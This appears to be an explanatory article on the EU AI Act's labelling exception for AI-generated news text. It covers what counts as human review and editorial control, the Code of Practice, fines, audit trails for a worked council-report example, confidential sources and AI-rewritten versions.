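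The requirement that a reviewer know the subject is easier to avoid than it first appears, because the Act says "human review *or* editorial control" and a publisher needs only one of them. The description of human review mentions knowledge of the subject but not the power to reject, and the reverse is true of editorial control. A general news editor with no medical training might not be qualified to review an AI-written article about diets and disease, but could still exercise editorial control over it by checking its sources and refusing to publish weak claims.

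Under point 135, the following don't qualify:

- checking only spelling or grammar
- having an editorial policy, if nobody applies it to the text
- automated review
- cursory approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the substance.

An editor may use a second model to check the text, but its verdict can't replace the editor's own. The newsrooms in Croatia and Italy that use AI systems to research, write and fact-check would therefore have to label their public-interest stories unless a person also checked them.

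The Commission set no minimum review time and no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. The test concerns what the reviewer did, so a text can qualify for the exception and still contain serious errors that a careful editor missed. A text with no errors needs a label if nobody checked it. This is sensible for a labelling rule, since a publisher has to decide on the label before it knows which errors the editor missed.

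One of the Commission's examples is rather lenient. The Commission accepts AI-generated public safety warnings that a public official has "approved" before distribution, and doesn't mention whether the official checked any facts. The rule against cursory approval presumably requires the official to do more than click a button, but a publisher looking for an easy standard could cite the example.

Under point 138, editorial responsibility can rest with an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company. The publisher should make its identity and contact details public in a place that is easy to find, such as the website's terms and conditions. (The AI label can't go there, because readers often don't read the terms.) A reader may therefore learn which company is responsible but not who checked the story. The German tabloid Express goes further by naming the responsible editor below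 each AI-assisted article.

The guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, and it could decide that publishers must do more or that lighter review is enough. Article 50(4) doesn't mention fact-checking, for example. But the Commission wrote the guidelines partly for the national authorities that enforce the Act, so a publisher that ignores them takes a risk.

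### One council report in three versions

For example, a newspaper in the EU might use a model to draft a 400-word story about a council's decision to close a swimming pool. The council's report says that officials expect to save €200,000 a year and that demolition will cost €150,000. The draft says the closure "will save" €200,000 a year and mentions the cost of demolition near the end.

If an editor only corrects two misspelt words in an AI-written story before approving it, the newspaper must label the story, even if the newspaper has a written policy that editors check every article.

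An editor who covers the council checks each statement against the report and listens to the interview with a campaigner. She changes "will save" to "officials expect to save" and approves the story. The publishing company holds editorial responsibility, and its contact details are on the website. The newspaper doesn't need to label the story, though it may, as the BBC does for AI-assisted stories that its journalists have reviewed.

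**Approved, then shortened by AI.** After the editor approves the story, an AI tool cuts it to 120 words for the newspaper's app, and nobody reads the result. The short version again says that the closure "will save" €200,000, and it leaves out the demolition. Under point 136, the exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after sign-off, which is a named person's recorded decision that a given version may be published. The newspaper must label the app version, and would have to even if the tool had made no mistakes. The full story on the website can remain unlabelled.

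The editor could avoid the label by checking the short version as well. The Commission doesn't say this explicitly, but it follows from Article 50(4), because a human would then have reviewed the text before publication. A 120-word story might contain six checkable statements. At the speed of the people in Irons and colleagues' experiment, checking them would take three to five minutes.

It is less clear which AI changes are "substantive". The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes how the Commission draws a similar line for a different rule, which requires AI companies to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output. Under that rule, grammar correction, formatting and minor polishing count as standard editing, but summaries, translations and substantial paraphrases don't. A publisher could reasonably use the same line after sign-off, but small edits can still change the meaning.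 For example, a tool that polishes a sentence by removing "officials expect to" turns a forecast into a fact. The safest rule for a newsroom is to have a person check every change AI makes after approval, however small.

### What the Code of Practice asks publishers to document

Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which appeared in final form on 10 June. Signing it is voluntary. According to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*, the Commission found in its 8 July opinion that the Code is adequate for showing compliance, but that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

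Commitment 4 of the Code covers human review. Signatories that aren't media companies must have a policy for reviewing text before publication, and the policy must include:

1. the name, role and contact details of the person or company with editorial responsibility
2. an overview of the procedures and staff that the organisation has assigned to the review.

They must also publish contact details for whoever is responsible. They don't have to document the review of any individual text, but they can choose to record what kind of review it had or how AI was involved.

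Media companies that work under editorial standards and a system of media regulation or self-regulation can rely on the exception by applying their existing review procedures. They may also use existing procedures for the Code's other internal processes, such as checking that labels are in place, as long as those procedures meet the requirements of the Code and the Act.

The word "applying" means that a newspaper whose rules require two people to read every story can't claim the exception for a story that neither of them read. It is less clear whether a weak existing procedure is enough. Many newspapers don't compare routine stories with their sources line by line. The European Commission makes fact-checking a minimum, but adds that this is "without prejudice" to media companies' existing procedures. A strict authority could insist on the minimum, and a newspaper could answer that its usual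 practice is enough. No court appears to have settled the question.

The Code's definitions also mistakenly describe the text that needs a label as text published without review *and* without anyone holding editorial responsibility. Read literally, this would excuse a publisher that accepts responsibility for text nobody has reviewed. The Act requires that publisher to use a label, because its exception requires both review and editorial responsibility, and the Act takes precedence over a voluntary code.

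News publishers have limited reason to sign the Code, since the Commission's guidelines already let them rely on existing procedures. A few have signed anyway. The European Commission (2026) lists 192 signatories to the section on users of AI systems, including the Lithuanian news sites 15min, Delfi and Lrytas. The authorities have said they will focus on whether signatories followed the Code, and they may take this into account when setting a fine. Publishers that haven't signed may get more requests for information.

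Some regulators may expect more than the Code requires. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated or Modified Content*, a summary by Luxembourg's media regulator, ALIA, lists the "traceability" of a reviewer's interventions among the signs of genuine human oversight. The final Commitment 4 doesn't require this for individual texts. But a bill in Luxembourg would put ALIA in charge of enforcing these rules, so a publisher there would be wise to keep some record of its reviews.

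### Fines and enforcement

A publisher that fails to add a required label risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is *lower*. A media group with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €30 million, and a small publisher with a turnover of €10 million could face one of up to €300,000. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, including a reader or a competitor.

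Authorities gained the power to enforce the rules in August 2026, as Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live* (2026) noted. By early December, no fine for unlabelled news text appears to have become public. This is weak evidence about how well publishers were complying, because the rule had applied for only four months and authorities may investigate without announcing it.

An authority would first have to establish that AI wrote or altered the text. Under the Code's section for AI companies, signatories commit to embedding an imperceptible watermark in text longer than about 150 words, though the Code acknowledges that the watermark may be unreliable in plain text. If the watermark survived the editor's changes, it could show that a model had produced the council story, but the authority would still have to ask the newspaper for evidence that the editor had checked the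 story.

### An audit trail for the council report

An audit trail is a record of how a text was made, checked, changed and approved, from which others can reconstruct the process. For the swimming-pool story it could contain nine records:

| Record | Entry for the story | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The council's report, as downloaded on the day; the interview recording | Shows what the editor could compare the draft with |
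| Prompt | The full instructions to the model | Shows whether the instructions caused an error |
| Model version | Its exact name and date | Helps find other stories with the same fault |
| Raw output | The 400-word draft before any edits | Shows which errors came from the model |
| Checks per claim | "€200,000 saving: report, page 7. Report says 'expect'. Corrected." | Shows what the editor compared |
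| Changes | "will save" became "officials expect to save" | Shows what the review altered |
| Reviewer | The editor's name and role | Shows who to ask |
| Time | Draft opened 10:05, approved 10:24 | Shows whether a proper check was possible |
| Approved version | The exact text the editor approved | Shows whether anything changed afterwards |

Keeping these nine records for an individual story is good practice, but Article 50(4) and the Code don't require any of them. The Act requires that the review take place and that someone hold editorial responsibility. Under the guidelines, the responsible party's identity and contact details should also be public. The overview of procedures and staff is mandatory only for signatories that aren't media companies. But the Commission expects publishers that haven't signed the Code to demonstrate how they complied, which could be difficult for a newspaper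 with no record of any review.

The raw output is worth keeping even if the prompt is on file, because the same model may write something different from the same prompt. A second checker also needs the raw output for independent spot checks.

The record of the approved version can prevent errors as well as explain them. The publishing system can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the approved text. Changing even a comma changes the hash. Just before publication, the system calculates the hash again and holds the story if the two don't match. For the app, the 120-word version wouldn't match the approved 400 words, so the system would send it to the editor or add a label.

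If a reader complains that the app version treats the saving as certain, the newspaper can trace the mistake in a few minutes. The report and the approved version both use the word "expect", so the shortening tool put the error back. Without the trail, the editor who corrected the sentence might get the blame.

The list of checks is the record that takes the most time. If noting each of 20 checks takes ten seconds, the editor needs more than three extra minutes per story. A newsroom that uses annotated fact-checking only needs to save its marked-up drafts. Other newsrooms could start by recording checks of accusations, quotations and numbers.

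### Approval without attention

The log in the example shows that the editor had the draft open for 19 minutes, but not whether she spent that time comparing it with the report. A ticked box beside each claim would not show that she had checked the claims either. Changes are better evidence of attention, since she could hardly have restored "officials expect" without knowing what the report said. But as with the portal physicians' edits, even a long list of changes doesn't show that a reviewer checked the important facts. A lack of changes is also ambiguous, because the draft may have needed none.

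A log is more useful for showing that a proper review did *not* happen. Reading the 400-word story once takes 100 seconds at 240 words a minute. If the editor approved it 40 seconds after opening it, she almost certainly didn't read it all, let alone open the council's report. A publisher can check for such cases automatically, but editors who know about the check can leave a draft open for longer without reading it more carefully.

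Asking for more detail in the log helps somewhat, because an editor who has to type the page number for each claim normally has to find the page, but can tick a box without knowing the source. If the model has already supplied page numbers, the editor can copy them. The log can only help a newsroom choose which stories to check again. To learn whether reviewers find errors, the newsroom needs planted errors or independent spot checks, as described above.

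A log also omits work done outside the system, such as with a journalist's own AI assistant, and any source that the model failed to find. In one test by Yu and colleagues, two of three AI systems failed to find figures from a publicly available German investigation, and the third gave wrong ones. All three answered correctly once they had the link. An editor who checked only what the systems had returned might never have learned that the investigation existed.

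#### Privacy and confidential sources

A complete audit trail can endanger confidential sources. Suppose a council employee secretly told the newspaper that the savings estimate was inflated, and a reporter pasted her notes into the prompt. The employee's name would then be in a searchable log, where a hacker or colleague might find it or a court might order its release. If the model runs on another company's servers, the reporter has also sent the notes to that company. The European Commission's Code states that its rules on review must not affect the protection of journalistic sources.

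The newspaper could write "Source A" in the log and keep the name elsewhere, where only the reporter and one editor can see it. The editor could then record that she had checked the claim against the reporter's notes. An outsider would have to trust her, but that is true of confidential sources generally.

Recordings and notes also contain personal information that never appears in the story, such as the campaigner's phone number or a remark about his health. EU data-protection law generally requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it, though member states can make exemptions for journalism. A newspaper could delete the recording after a set period and keep the list of checks for longer. In July 2026 the Commission and the EU's data-protection board were still preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act fits with data-protection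 law.

The log also monitors the reviewers. Recording when an editor approved a story seems reasonable, but recording every mouse movement to measure her attention would be intrusive and wouldn't prove that she was thinking about the text.

### Whether the exception rewards nominal review

The exception gives publishers a motive to claim more review than they do. Yu and colleagues cite research suggesting that disclosing AI use can make a text seem less credible, so a publisher may well prefer to avoid the label. Outsiders can't see what the editor did, and the Code requires no record of it. The easiest way to avoid the label is therefore to have somebody click "approve" and call it review. Yu and colleagues doubt in general that human approval is enough evidence of editorial control.

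A publisher that does this is breaking the rules as the Commission reads them, since cursory approval doesn't count. It also remains responsible under other laws if the text defames someone. Removing the exception could make matters worse. If every AI-drafted story needed the same label, a newspaper that spent 15 minutes checking a story would get no credit for it, and readers couldn't tell that story from one nobody had read.

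These are good reasons to have an exception, but it isn't easy to enforce. An authority that suspects a review was only nominal may find no records to examine. Requiring detailed records for every story would help, but it would also give state authorities a reason to inspect journalists' notes, which a hostile government could abuse. The Code doesn't require such records, which is probably the right choice.

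Publishers could instead keep the records voluntarily and let a press council or an outside auditor check a sample. They could also tell readers, for example, that AI drafted a story and which editor checked it. Readers now cannot tell whether a person wrote an unlabelled story or only reviewed a model's draft. Neither measure would guarantee careful checking, but a publisher that had named an editor would find it harder to claim later that nobody in particular was responsible.

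### One approval and many versions

Yu and colleagues also object that an editor who approves an article hasn't approved the versions that a model later makes from it. In their test, Google's Gemini wrote versions for language learners and for specialists, and on average about a third of the essential facts in the two versions appeared in only one of them. Readers of the same story would therefore learn different facts, even though each version might be accurate.

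Point 136 of the guidelines largely resolves this objection, because text that AI reformulates after sign-off counts as AI-generated again. If the newspaper offers the swimming-pool story in five versions for different groups of readers, it has to review or label each one. The European Commission likewise considers an AI-supported translation of a human-written article exempt if a human has reviewed it. The reviewer would presumably need to know both languages.

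If the story has three essential facts and each takes 33 seconds to check, an editor can check them in five versions in just over eight minutes. The editor would catch the omissions that Yu and colleagues measured but not a false statement elsewhere in the text, so this is probably too little to count as fact-checking the content. Checking 1,000 versions this way would take about 27 hours, so a label is the only realistic option. Readers would learn from the label that AI had altered the story, but not that their version left out the cost of demolition.

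The rule is weakest when each version of a text has only one reader. The Commission's chatbot example suggests that a summary made for a single user isn't published text, so the newspaper wouldn't have to review or label it under Article 50(4). But the user in that example asked for the summary. The guidelines' discussion of published text doesn't cover a newspaper that automatically rewrites its front page for each subscriber, which is closer to ordinary publishing.
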